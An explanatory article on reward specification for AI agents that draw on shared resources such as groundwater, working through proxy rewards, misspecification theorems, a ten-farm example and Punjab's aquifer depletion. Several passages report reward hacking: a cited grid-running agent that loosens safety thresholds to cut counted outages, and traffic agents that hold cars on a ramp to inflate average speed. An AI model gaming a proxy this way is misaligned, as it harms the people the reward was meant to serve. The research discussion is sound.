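# Reward specification for AI agents that draw on shared resources such as groundwater

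## What is a common-pool resource, and what does it mean to reward an agent for using one?

An AI agent is a computer program that acts on the world by itself, for instance by opening and closing irrigation valves. Reward specification means choosing the agent's reward, which is the number that people train or instruct it to make as large as possible. A farm might choose crop yield. If the farm's water comes from a tank that nobody else uses, the agent's effect on the supply matters only to the farm. But a well draws on an aquifer, a layer of porous rock or sediment that holds water underground, and the neighbours' wells usually reach the same water, so the agent's pumping can affect their supply too.

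Economists and political scientists call an aquifer like this a common-pool resource. In such a resource, excluding users is hard, mostly because it is expensive, and what one user takes is gone for the others. Nobody can fence off water that moves underground, and anyone who owns land above it and can pay for drilling can reach it. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) counts groundwater basins and the atmosphere among common-pool resources, along with human constructions such as irrigation systems and the World Wide Web.

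The problem changes if a resource lacks either property. National defence is a public good because a country cannot easily leave one resident unprotected, and protecting that resident leaves just as much protection for everyone else. A loaf of bread is a private good because the baker can refuse to hand it over and only one person can eat it. Groundwater is hard to withhold, like defence, but can be used up, like bread. These properties can change. *The Commons*, a research review by Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023), gives the example of barbed wire, which made it cheap to keep others off land in the American West and so allowed people to privatise it. Metering every well and entitling someone to shut it off would similarly make groundwater easier to withhold.

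### Stock, recharge and overdraft

The water that an aquifer holds is its stock. The water that flows back into it each year, mostly rain and river water seeping down, is its recharge. Overdraft means pumping more in a year than recharge replaces. USGS's *Groundwater Decline and Depletion*, a page by the US Geological Survey, compares the stock to money in a bank account: withdrawals can exceed deposits for a while, and the balance falls. (Some definitions are stricter. InTeGrate's *Overdraft* (2017), a set of teaching materials, reserves the word for cases where pumping greatly exceeds inflow and water levels keep dropping.)

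Groundwater depletion causes problems long before an aquifer is empty. As the water table sinks, pumps use more energy to lift the water further, and some owners have to lower their pumps or drill deeper wells. Other well owners in the area bear these costs along with the owner whose pumping caused them.

The bank comparison leaves out natural outflow. An aquifer that nobody pumps still loses water to streams and springs, and in the long run this outflow equals the recharge. According to a USGS fact sheet, pumped water must therefore come from extra recharge, smaller outflow, or the stock. Farms that together pump exactly the yearly recharge are not in overdraft, but streams will eventually stop receiving that water.

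How long the damage lasts depends on how the resource is replenished. Fish reproduce, so a fishery can recover in years if the boats stay away and enough breeding adults are left. If too few are left, it may not recover at all. An aquifer refills only as fast as rain gets through the soil and rock above, and a year without pumping doesn't speed that up. In dry country, very little rain gets that far. For the Kansas part of the High Plains Aquifer, Steward, Bruss and colleagues (2013), in *Tapping unsustainable groundwater stores for agricultural production in the High Plains Aquifer*, put recharge at 15% of pumping, so very roughly 85 of every 100 litres that farmers pump there come out of the stock. Once depleted, the aquifer would take 500 to 1,300 years on average to refill.

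A lot of groundwater is older than that. Hydrologists call it fossil groundwater if it has been underground for more than about 12,000 years. Fossil groundwater probably makes up more than half of all groundwater in the top kilometre of the Earth's land, according to *Widespread and increased drilling of wells into fossil aquifers in the USA* (GebreEgziabher, Jasechko and Perrone, 2022). The hydrologist Tom Gleeson and an international team estimated that less than 6% of groundwater in the top two kilometres is renewable within a human lifetime, according to the news site ScienceAlert.

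To know whether fossil water will run out, you need to compare pumping with recharge, because the water's age only shows how long it has been underground. Some hydrologists call fossil water non-renewable, and *Diffusion-Controlled Solute and Isotope Transport in the Milk River Aquifer System*, a study of an aquifer under Alberta and Montana, describes it as effectively non-renewable on human time scales. GebreEgziabher and colleagues are more careful, and probably right to be. They found that the places in the United States where many wells reach fossil water are not always the places where water levels are falling. But where pumping has already emptied an old stock and recharge is close to zero, the stock will not refill within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

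### Open access and common property

The term "common-pool resource" describes the resource itself and leaves open who is allowed to use it, though people have often confused the two questions. In *Private and Common Property Rights*, Ostrom (2000) distinguishes open access from common property. Under open access, no one has the legal right to exclude anyone. Under common property, the members of a defined group may use the resource and exclude outsiders. An aquifer is open access if anyone with a drill may tap it, and common property if it is controlled by an association of farms that can turn down new wells.

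A resource that its users manage together can become open access without anybody intending it. Ostrom describes how, from the 1960s on, many developing countries worried about conservation nationalised land and water that local users had been managing by their own rules. The local rules lost their legal standing, and the governments lacked the money and staff to police the resources. The resources were then legally government property but open access in practice.

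*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), the most famous argument about shared resources, is about open access, though Hardin didn't say so at first. It describes a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly all of its value (+1) but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing (−1), because all the herdsmen share that damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's proposed solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant measures such as taxes and fines that a majority of the people affected accept.

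Ostrom and colleagues replied that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable", because people who can talk to, watch and penalise each other often write their own rules and keep a resource going for generations. One of their cases was the grassland that stretches across Mongolia, southern Siberia and northern China. About a tenth of the Mongolian part, which was still under traditional group property, had degraded, compared with three-quarters of the Russian part and more than a third of the Chinese part, both of which had been organised into state collectives. Ostrom identified eight features that the long-lasting cases tend to share, known as the design principles.

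The grassland comparison is loose, since the three countries differ in much more than their property rules, but Hardin later conceded the main point. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) said his weightiest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". His entry for Econlib, an online economics library, gives a counterexample from England, where some villages protected their common pastures by "stinting", a fixed limit on how many animals each herdsman could keep. The remaining disagreement between the two seems to be mostly about how often users limit their own use without a higher authority forcing them to.

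### Rewards, proxies and instructions

Hardin's herdsman is a person doing a sum. Reinforcement learning can produce much the same behaviour in software. It is a way of training an agent by trial and error: the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to higher rewards become more likely. In 2017 Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, applied this to a video game in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples hang nearby. Each agent learns to maximise its own long-run total,

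V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the agent's reward now, r₁ is its reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, an apple ten steps from now is worth about a third of an apple now.

In this formula, an apple that another agent collects adds nothing to V. Apples left on the tree add to V only to the extent that this agent expects to pick them, or the ones that grow beside them, later.

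Choosing r is hard because designers can rarely measure what they actually want. A farming family may want a decent living from its land for the next forty years, and people in the surrounding region may also want drinking water and running rivers, but a sensor or a weighbridge measures only yield. A measurable stand-in like yield is called a proxy reward, and it works well as long as it rises and falls with the real goal. Social media engagement is a familiar example of a proxy that diverged from the real goal. The textbook section *Social Impact* points out that choosing posts to maximise engagement is known to promote extreme views. Yield can diverge from the real goal because a tonne of maize counts the same whether it was grown with this year's rain or with groundwater from the last ice age.

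Many newer agents are LLM agents, which act on instructions in words and did not learn their task from a reward for it. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. On a farm, an LLM agent might read soil-moisture figures and a weather forecast, send a command to the pump, check the result and carry on. For such an agent, "reward" can mean the training signal, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to shape the model before anyone puts it to work. It can also mean the instruction. If a farmer types "maximise this season's yield", the model receives no numerical reward to learn from, but the farmer has still named a quantity and asked the agent to increase it.

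Training signals and instructions can both be called rewards, since both define what the agent should count, but they work differently. A training signal acts through a great many repetitions, and an agent that started from nothing and learned only from yield has no other source of restraint. An instruction takes effect immediately, and the farmer can rewrite it in a minute. The model also interprets it using what it learned earlier, which may include the idea that one shouldn't drain the neighbours' wells. So an LLM agent with an instruction about yield might hold back where an agent trained only on yield would not, or it might follow the instruction literally. It takes experiments to find out which, because the wording isn't enough to predict it.

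### Two failures and three remedies

A reward can leave out something that matters even when a single agent has an aquifer to itself. If its reward is this season's yield, water left for later seasons adds nothing to the reward, and the agent may empty the aquifer its owner was relying on. The owner at least has good reason to notice the omission and correct the reward.

Things can also go wrong when several agents each bear only part of the harm they cause. *Social Impact* gives an example in which a hundred people each choose whether to drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver and does 100 units of damage to the environment, which the hundred people share equally, so the driver bears 1 of it. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Whatever the others do, a person gains a net 9 by driving and 1 by walking, so everybody drives. Each person then gains 10, suffers 100 and ends up at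 −90, when all of them could have had 1 if everybody had walked. Economists call the other 99 units of each driver's damage an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Nobody has made a mistake about their own interests, and nobody can fix the outcome alone, because a person who switches to walking loses 8 units and still bears a share of the damage from the other 99 cars.

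Perolat and colleagues' apple game shows how much the presence of others can matter. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, because stripping the trees would have left it without apples later. Groups of agents on a larger map, each with the same kind of reward, learned to strip the trees. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they were still moving at random. The harvest recovered later, after the agents had learned to temporarily remove one another from the game. The maps differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is hard to blame the collapse on a badly chosen reward when that kind of reward had worked for a single agent.

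On real farmland, both failures tend to occur together. For example, ten farms might pump from one aquifer, each using an agent that maximises yield. Each agent's reward omits even its own farm's pumping bill, and each farm's pumping also raises the bills of the other nine. Adding the farm's own bill to the reward would fix the first problem but leave most of the second.

Researchers and regulators have three main kinds of remedy. An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond its task, so lowering the water table lowers the reward even if nobody mentioned the neighbours. An external rule is a limit, price or sanction that someone other than the agent or its designer sets and enforces, such as a yearly cap on each well, or the tax of 99 per driver that *Social Impact* proposes for its hundred commuters. A multi-stakeholder reward includes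 the welfare of several parties, with a weight for each, so an agent working for one farm would lose reward if a neighbour's pumping bill rose.

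## Why does an agent rewarded for yield take too much water?

In this hypothetical example, ten identical farms sit above one aquifer, and each has an agent that decides how much to pump this season. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

A farm that pumps w units of water grows a crop worth 12w − w²/2, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The first adds 11.5 to the value of the crop and the fifth adds 7.5. After the twelfth, the crop has all the water it can use. Lifting a unit to the surface costs 0.1 × W, where W is the total that all ten farms pump, because heavier pumping lowers the water table for everyone. A farm's payoff for the season is the crop less the pumping bill:

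payoff = 12w − w²/2 − 0.1Ww

Recharge is 40 units a year.

### Three ways to count

An agent that maximises yield considers only the crop, not the cost of pumping. Once it has pumped w units of water, an extra unit adds 12 − w to the crop, so it keeps pumping until w = 12. Ten such agents pump 120 units. At that total, every unit costs 12 to lift, so each farm pays 144 to water a crop worth 72.

A profit maximiser counts the farm's own bill as well. An extra unit costs 0.1W to lift, and it also makes all the farm's other units slightly dearer, which adds 0.1w. The agent stops where the gain equals these costs:

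12 − w = 0.1W + 0.1w

All ten farms are alike, so W = 10w, and the equation becomes 12 = 2.1w. Each farm pumps 5.71.

The joint optimum maximises the ten farms' total profit. If every farm pumps w, each farm's payoff is 12w − 1.5w², which peaks at w = 4.

| | Pumped per farm | Total pumped | Overdraft | Crop per farm | Bill per farm | Payoff per farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield maximisers | 12 | 120 | 80 | 72 | 144 | −72 |
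| Profit maximisers | 5.71 | 57.1 | 17.1 | 52.2 | 32.7 | 19.6 |
| Joint optimum | 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Total pumping falls from 120 units to 57 when the wrong reward is corrected, and each owner can make that correction alone. Suppose one owner switches to an agent rewarded for profit while the other nine farms keep their yield maximisers. Those nine pump 108 units between them, which makes water so expensive that the new agent pumps only 1 unit and earns 0.6 instead of losing 72.

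The farms must coordinate to reduce total pumping from 57 to 40. If one farm cuts its pumping from 5.71 to 4 while the others carry on, it loses 1.8 and its neighbours gain 8.8 between them. Even if all ten agree to pump 4, each farm can do better by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. Its best choice is then to pump 7, which raises its payoff from 24 to 29.4 and cuts each neighbour's to 22.8. The neighbours' extra cost is an externality, which a profit maximiser's reward leaves out.

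The first correction provides most of the financial gain in this example, at 91.6 per farm compared with 4.4 for the second. But ten agents with a sensible private reward still pump 43% more water than recharge replaces.

The joint optimum matches recharge only because of the numbers chosen. The payoff formula covers a single season and includes neither recharge nor the stock. With other numbers, the most profitable total withdrawal could easily exceed recharge.

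### A theorem about incomplete rewards

If all ten farms increase their pumping from zero, yield and profit rise together until each farm pumps 4 units. After that, yield keeps rising while profit falls. Profit returns to zero at 8 units and reaches −72 at 12. An owner who cautiously tested the agent at low pumping would have found that yield worked well as a proxy reward.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that something like this happens with a wide class of incomplete rewards. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as the size of the harvest and the amount of water in the ground. A utility function U gives the overall value of a state of the world and increases with every attribute. Because resources are limited, each possible state s must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also increases with every attribute, so having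 more of one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute k has a lowest possible level, b_k.

The person can describe only J of these L attributes to the agent, where J is smaller than L. The agent receives a proxy reward that depends only on those J attributes and increases whenever any of them increases. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy reward is as high as it can go.

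By the first theorem, if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose some water is still in the ground. The agent could take a little more of it, which would free up room under the constraint for a slightly bigger harvest. That would raise the proxy, so the process hadn't settled.

An attribute at its minimum may be no great loss, so a second theorem addresses how bad the outcome can be. For any utility level u, however low, the agent ends up at a state worth no more than u if the lowest possible level of a missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of this type exactly when, for each u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that changing the state far enough in any direction makes it impossible or bad.

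The set of states worth at least u is compact, so some state in it has the set's highest proxy reward. Reducing the missing attribute in that state frees room to increase a rewarded one, which raises the proxy reward further. The highest possible proxy reward must therefore lie outside the set, among the states worth less than u, and an agent that gets close enough to it has to leave the set.

Diminishing returns are usually enough to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it is compact if two more technical conditions hold and each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it uses, as its amount increases. They give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward the algorithm for only two of them. Whichever two they pick, total utility eventually drops below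 its starting level.

### Where the theorem applies to groundwater

If more pumping always increased yield, the first theorem would apply directly. An agent rewarded for yield would pump until the aquifer was empty, or at least until its pumps could no longer reach the water.

The theorem doesn't apply to the ten-farm example, because it assumes that giving up some of an attribute missing from the reward always makes room for more of a rewarded one. That stops being true at 12 units of water per farm. A thirteenth unit adds nothing to the crop, so the agents stop at a total of 120 units, however much water is left.

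Even with this limit, the total of 120 units is three times recharge and would empty a stock of 800 units in ten years. The stock shrinks if the crop's needs level off above recharge. If recharge were 120, the same ten agents would not deplete it, though they would still lose money on pumping. Yield also levels off only on a fixed field with a fixed crop. An agent that can irrigate more land or switch to a thirstier crop has a use for the thirteenth unit.

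The second theorem also requires the worst case to be bad enough. A stock of water can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. An empty aquifer might be a tolerable loss where farmers could go back to growing crops on rain, but it would be a disaster for a town with no other drinking water.

Both theorems concern one agent and one person, so they explain the fall from 120 to 57 better than the fall from 57 to 40. They could apply to all ten farms if the "person" stood for the whole district and the attributes included every farm's costs. But then someone would have to choose rewards on behalf of the district, and usually nobody does that on real farmland.

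A farm could keep changing the reward, which is one of the solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer. The owner regularly reviews and rewards whichever attributes matter most at the time, for instance yield while the aquifer is full and a higher water table once it has dropped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round then improves on the last, up to a point, as long as the agent changes things slowly between reviews and never destroys one thing without gaining another. Without the second condition, the best the owner can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the agent off immediately. Groundwater usually changes slowly enough for yearly reviews, but the owner needs to measure it.

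Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study very capable agents with fixed rewards that score only outcomes. They show that, under certain conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Very roughly, this amount is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the preferred ones are unattainable. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

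This result probably adds little to the groundwater case. Its basic version assumes that the agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is, although an extension allows this within groups of similar outcomes. With groundwater, a water table one metre lower is obviously a bit worse than today's. The theorem also concerns settings where random behaviour is safe and only great competence is dangerous, whereas even a pump on a timer can help drain an aquifer.

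### What kind of mistake is a reward for yield?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort wrong rewards into three kinds. With misweighting, the proxy reward counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. With a wrong ontology, it uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. With a wrong scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. Their example is a city that monitors traffic only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

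They trained agents of different sizes on nine such proxies, in simulations of road traffic, Covid policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small models learned to merge the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models kept their cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp never completed their commutes.

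As the models grew, five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true reward, and in four of those five the change was sudden. These five were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with a wrong ontology, and the only one with a wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish which kind of mistake is worst. In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have seen nothing wrong.

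How to classify a yield reward depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was the farm's profit, yield leaves out the pumping bill. That looks like misweighting, with the bill given a weight of zero, although Pan and colleagues classify a similar omission, a Covid reward that ignored political costs, as wrong ontology. If the aim was a decent living for the family, tonnes of maize are the wrong quantity to reward, which is clearly a wrong ontology.

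Yield is also a means to that living, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can do when it is rewarded for a means. The agent in the paper moves between three states. The first gives no reward, the second gives a reward of −1, and the third gives a large reward but sends the agent back to the first for a long wait. The agent can reach the third state only through the second. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the large reward for being in the second state, and the large reward is big enough and the wait long enough, the agent stays in the second state forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step. The details differ for the ten farms, but the yield maximisers do something similar when they grow the largest possible harvest at a loss.

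If the aim was to benefit everyone above the aquifer for the next forty years, yield is also too narrow a measure, because it covers only one farm and one season. Rewarding profit instead accounts for the pumping bill but keeps the same narrow scope, so overdraft continues at 57.

The narrow scope is a mistake if the designer works for the whole district. But if the designer works for a single farm, profit may be exactly the right reward, and the agent that pumps 5.71 is working as intended. The district can therefore have a problem even though none of the ten designers has made an error.

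### Is coordination worth the trouble?

In 1980 the economists Gisser and Sánchez argued that coordination gains farmers almost nothing. They compared two ways of using an aquifer. In the first, farmers pump until the last unit of water is worth just what it costs to lift today. In the second, a planner chooses the pumping that maximises the farmers' combined profit over time, with later profits discounted. Esteban and Albiac, in *Groundwater and Ecosystems Damages*, set out the model. Its central equation describes the height of the water table, H:

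A × S × (change in H per year) = R − (1 − α)W

A is the aquifer's area, and S is its storativity, the volume of water the aquifer releases per unit of area when the water table drops by one unit. R is recharge, W is pumping, and α is the share of pumped water that seeps back down.

When A × S is very large, even heavy pumping barely lowers the water table. Any rise in pumping costs is so far in the future that, after discounting, it counts for almost nothing today, so the planner pumps nearly as much as the uncoordinated farmers. Gisser and Sánchez found this both mathematically and in figures for the Pecos Basin in New Mexico. Since regulation costs money, they saw no case for it there. Many later studies confirmed the result, which became known as the Gisser-Sánchez effect.

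The uncoordinated farmers pay for their own pumping, so the result concerns the gap between farmers maximising their own profits and the joint optimum. It does not support rewarding an agent for yield.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the conditions. Koundouri, in *Potential for groundwater management*, says the most important one in the theoretical literature is a very steep decline in the value of extra water. Farmers then want nearly the same amount of water whatever it costs them, so a planner can improve little. In the ten-farm example, if the crop is worth 12w − 5w² instead of 12w − w²/2, profit maximisers pump 1.08 each, close to the joint optimum of 1. Coordination then raises profit by less than 1%, compared with about 22% in the original example.

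Another condition is a fixed number of users. Martin (2011), in *Is the gain from a groundwater management policy insignificant?*, finds that the result breaks down when new users can enter. Go back to the original crop and let ten more farms drill into the same aquifer. Twenty profit maximisers pump 77 units in total and earn 9.0 each, so all twenty together make less than the first ten did. The joint optimum for twenty farms would pay 14.4 each, and coordination is now worth 60%. (It would also mean pumping 48 units, which is more than recharge.)

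The model also leaves out everyone except the farmers. *Is the Gisser and Sanchez model too simple* criticises it for omitting the benefits of water that nobody pumps, and for assuming that pumping costs rise in a straight line as the water table falls. Esteban and Albiac add a cost for ecosystem damage, proportional to the volume of overdraft. Unlike higher pumping costs, this damage counts from the first year, so discounting doesn't make it negligible. With that cost included, the planner's path no longer converges on the farmers' path, even in a very large aquifer.

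They apply the extended model to two aquifers in La Mancha, in southern Spain, and find large gains from management. In the western aquifer, where pumping was out of control, the falling water table had helped to dry up 80 kilometres of the upper Guadiana river and much of the surrounding wetland, including parts of a national park. Their straight-line damage cost probably understates the harm because, as they acknowledge, a wetland can collapse suddenly and may not recover when the water returns.

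Bierkens, van Beek and Wanders (2024), in *Gisser-Sánchez revisited*, tested the Gisser-Sánchez effect globally with a model that also tracks how pumping reduces river flow. They found the effect worldwide, but only when they ignored environmental costs. When they included those costs, the best policy noticeably slowed the decline of groundwater in many of the areas with the worst depletion and left society better off.

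So Gisser and Sánchez were probably right about the question they asked. A fixed group of farmers above a huge aquifer, all paying their own pumping costs, may gain little from an agreement among themselves, though the people who depend on the river may gain a great deal from it.

### When an owner prefers to use up the stock

Even the best policy in these models often draws the stock down, but more slowly. A sole owner of an aquifer whose reward perfectly described their wishes might still choose to empty it.

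Clark's classic argument in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) shows that a single owner who wants only profit may do best by wiping out a species. This isn't a tragedy of the commons, because nobody else is competing for the animals. Suppose a whale population grows by 4% a year and money in the bank earns 8%. If whales aren't getting more valuable, and even the last ones are worth the cost of catching, the owner makes more by killing them all and banking the proceeds.

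Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that the starting stock also matters. When the benefit of a harvest isn't proportional to its size, an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best choice only if the stock starts small.

Groundwater with almost no recharge is a harsher case than whales because it doesn't grow. An owner still has reasons to pump slowly. Water left in the ground keeps pumping costs down, it may become more valuable as it gets scarcer, and a crop can use only so much in one season. But the owner's choice is how fast to use the water, since unpumped water never irrigates anything.

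Whether saving water is worthwhile for a farm's owner depends largely on the discount rate. At the joint optimum, one more unit of water adds 8 to a farm's crop. If the owner saves that unit for thirty years, that 8 is worth 4.4 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and less than 0.5 at 10%. An owner who is in debt or expects to sell the farm soon may reasonably use the higher rate.

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ plays the same role, and engineers may choose it to make training work well without considering the farm's future. Even with a γ of 0.99, if the agent makes one decision a day, a harvest a year from now counts for only about 2.5% as much as the same harvest today. Such an agent could drain the aquifer of a family that wanted to farm there for generations, even if the rest of its reward was right.

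A falling water table alone is therefore weak evidence of a wrong reward. It could also come from a lack of coordination, or from an owner who knowingly prefers money now to money later. The yield maximisers are an easier case because they lose 72 in the same season they pump, which no discount rate can justify. For a real aquifer, one has to find out what the people who decided on the pumping were trying to maximise and what a unit of water cost them.

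## What was being maximised when Punjab's groundwater was drawn down?

Most farmers in Punjab, a state in north-western India, pay nothing to run the pump for another hour, because the state government gives them free electricity. The national government buys their rice and wheat at a price it announces in advance. A farmer who cares only about the farm's income therefore has good reason to pump about as much as a yield maximiser would.

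### How pumping became free

Farmers in Punjab used to grow maize, pearl millet, pulses and oilseeds. In the late 1970s and early 1980s they switched to wheat in winter and paddy (rice, usually grown in flooded fields) in summer (Dabas 2022, *Falling Groundwater Table and Rising Pollution*). *Perceptions of air pollution from stubble burning and its health risks* reports that by 2015 the state supplied 24.2% of the rice and 41.5% of the wheat in India's national grain pool. The two crops now use more than 80% of the state's groundwater.

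The guaranteed price, which India calls the minimum support price, made this switch safe. Normally, when farmers plant more of a crop, its price falls and some of them move to other crops. A guaranteed buyer removes that check, and pays the same for a tonne of rice however much groundwater went into it. Jagdish Singh, who farms six acres in Jalandhar district, told ThePrint that he saw no reason to grow anything but wheat and rice, since no other crop has the guarantee (*Low enrolment & farmers 'unpaid' in Punjab's 'Pani Bachao, Paise Kamao' scheme*). He said that if too many farmers grow potatoes one season, he might get only 10 rupees a kilo.

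Indian states began subsidising electricity for farmers in the 1970s to raise food production, according to the consulting firm MicroSave (2021). Most farmers used it to run tubewells, which are deep bored wells with a pump. As tubewells multiplied, to save money, most electricity suppliers stopped installing meters and charged a flat rate instead. A farmer then paid the same whether the pump ran for one hour or eight, so an extra hour of pumping added nothing to the bill. Punjab abolished the bill entirely in 1996, according to *When the remedy is worse than the disease*, a policy article from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres.

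*Long term influence of groundwater preservation policy on stubble burning* (Kant, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of tubewells in Punjab rose from 0.19 million in 1970 to 1.47 million in 2019. A farmer who relies on rain or a canal notices a dry year immediately because the field gets less water. A farmer with a tubewell can make up the difference with groundwater, so the shortage shows up only as a slightly lower water table.

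A lower water table raises the cost of pumping, but in Punjab the state pays that bill. Farmers still pay to deepen their wells and buy stronger pumps, but those costs come years after the pumping that caused them and depend mostly on how much their neighbours pumped. Once a farmer has paid them, each further hour of pumping is free again.

The state rations electricity to between four and eight hours a day. According to J-PAL's *Replacing an inefficient policy of free agricultural electricity in India*, a project page from a research centre that runs policy trials, the purpose is to control state spending. Limiting hours restrains pumping only until the farmer fits a bigger pump.

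In the ten-farm example, free power would remove the pumping bill from each farm's payoff, and a profit maximiser would then pump 12 units, the same as a yield maximiser. Each farm would end the season 72 ahead and leave the state a bill of 144. Rewarding an AI agent for profit rather than yield produced most of the benefit in that example, but it would make very little difference on a farm in Punjab, because the farmers there already count their money correctly and the water has no price.

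The governments that set these prices mainly wanted grain, which was sensible for a country that had recently been short of food. Dabas says that neither the national government nor the states worried about sustainability while the new crops were securing the food supply. *Direct Benefit Transfers for Electricity* (Ryan and Sudarshan, 2019) attributes the policy's later survival to the political power of the farmers' unions. Many small farmers also couldn't farm at a profit without free power, as J-PAL points out, though large farmers receive much of the subsidy.

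### What the official figures measure

India's official measure of pressure on groundwater is the stage of extraction:

stage of extraction = (water pumped in a year ÷ annual extractable resource) × 100

The extractable resource is recharge minus an allowance for natural outflow to rivers and springs. An area counts as over-exploited if its extraction exceeds 100% of this resource. The Central Ground Water Board, the national agency responsible for these assessments, put Punjab at 163.76% in 2023. The figures in the two latest assessments are lower. In this table, water is in billion cubic metres, and blocks are subdivisions of a district.

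| Assessment | Recharge | Extractable | Pumped | Overdraft | Stage of extraction | Over-exploited blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18.60 | 16.80 | 26.27 | 7.67 | 156.36% | 111 of 153 |
| 2026 | 19.14 | 17.29 | 26.32 | 7.18 | 152.22% | 110 of 153 |

The 2025 recharge figure comes from a minister's written reply to parliament, which the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported in July 2026. The other 2025 figures are from NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling*, and the 2026 figures are from the environmental magazine Down To Earth. The overdraft column is pumping minus recharge.

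An extraction stage of 152% means that farms and towns pump 52% more than the extractable amount. NDTV misread this measure in its summary, which says extraction exceeds recharge "by 156%". In 2026, pumping exceeded recharge by about 38%.

The water table has dropped by roughly 14 metres since 1998, from less than 8 metres below the surface to more than 21. In the worst districts, Sangrur and Barnala, it falls by over a metre a year. This is depletion rather than collapse, except where wells have failed, because farmers have mostly been able to reach the water by drilling deeper. Small farmers, however, may not be able to afford a deeper well. Deeper water also often contains more salt, fluoride and uranium, which matters to anyone who drinks it.

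Samanpreet Kaur Baweja, a soil and water scientist at Punjab Agricultural University, told NDTV of a Central Ground Water Board warning that Punjab will exhaust its aquifer to a depth of 300 metres by 2039. That is hard to reconcile with the state's average decline of half a metre a year, which would put the water table less than 30 metres down by then. Even a decline several times faster would leave it far short of 300 metres. Baweja's colleague Kamal Vatta gives a more believable forecast, in which farming gets steadily more expensive and unequal, rather than the water running out everywhere on one date.

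### Did canals bring the figure down?

Pumping in Punjab still exceeds recharge by 7 billion cubic metres, so the state as a whole is losing water. The lower stage of extraction in the 2026 assessment only means that the stock is shrinking more slowly. When the assessment came out, Punjab's water resources minister, Barinder Kumar Goyal, announced the first improvement in groundwater levels for decades, Global Punjab TV reported in August 2026. But Kant and colleagues found an earlier improvement in well measurements between 2010 and 2013.

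Bajwa (2026) reports in *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall from 115 to 110* that the assessment links the recent change to canals. Canals can help because farmers who get canal water can switch off their pumps, and because water that leaks from canals and irrigated fields adds to recharge.

Pumping rose slightly between the 2025 and 2026 assessments, from 26.27 to 26.32. The stage of extraction fell only because the estimate of extractable water rose. With the 2025 estimate, the 2026 stage would have been 156.7%. Crediting canals with the increase in extractable water would require knowing how much of the extra recharge leaked from canals and how much came from rain.

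The case for crediting canals is stronger over a longer period. Baltej Pannu, a spokesman for the state's ruling party, compares 2025–26 with 2021–22, when pumping was 28.01 billion cubic metres and the stage was 163.80%. Less pumping accounts for about 10 of the 11.6 percentage points by which the stage has fallen since then. Pannu also says that farmers now use 80–82% of the available canal water, up from about 21% in 2022. If canal use really did almost quadruple, a 6% fall in pumping is rather small. The canals may carry little water compared with the wells, or some farmers may use canal water on top of groundwater. The government has also lined over 1,000 kilometres of canals with concrete. The lining gets more water to the far end but probably reduces the leakage that refills the aquifer, although the government has also built recharge points along the repaired canals.

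Down To Earth agrees that areas with better canal access have shown signs of relief, but argues that a bigger canal network can't be a permanent solution while irrigation takes 24.95 of the 26.32 billion cubic metres pumped. Most pumps have no meter, so the pumping totals are estimates, and small year-to-year changes may not be real.

### A law about planting dates

In 2009 Punjab passed the Preservation of Subsoil Water Act, which forbids farmers to sow rice seed before 10 May or to transplant the seedlings into the fields before 10 June. The state later moved the transplanting date to 20 June. Neighbouring Haryana passed a similar law. The weeks before the monsoon are hot and dry, so a farmer who plants then has to flood the field with groundwater, and much of it evaporates. Rice planted later gets more of its water from rain.

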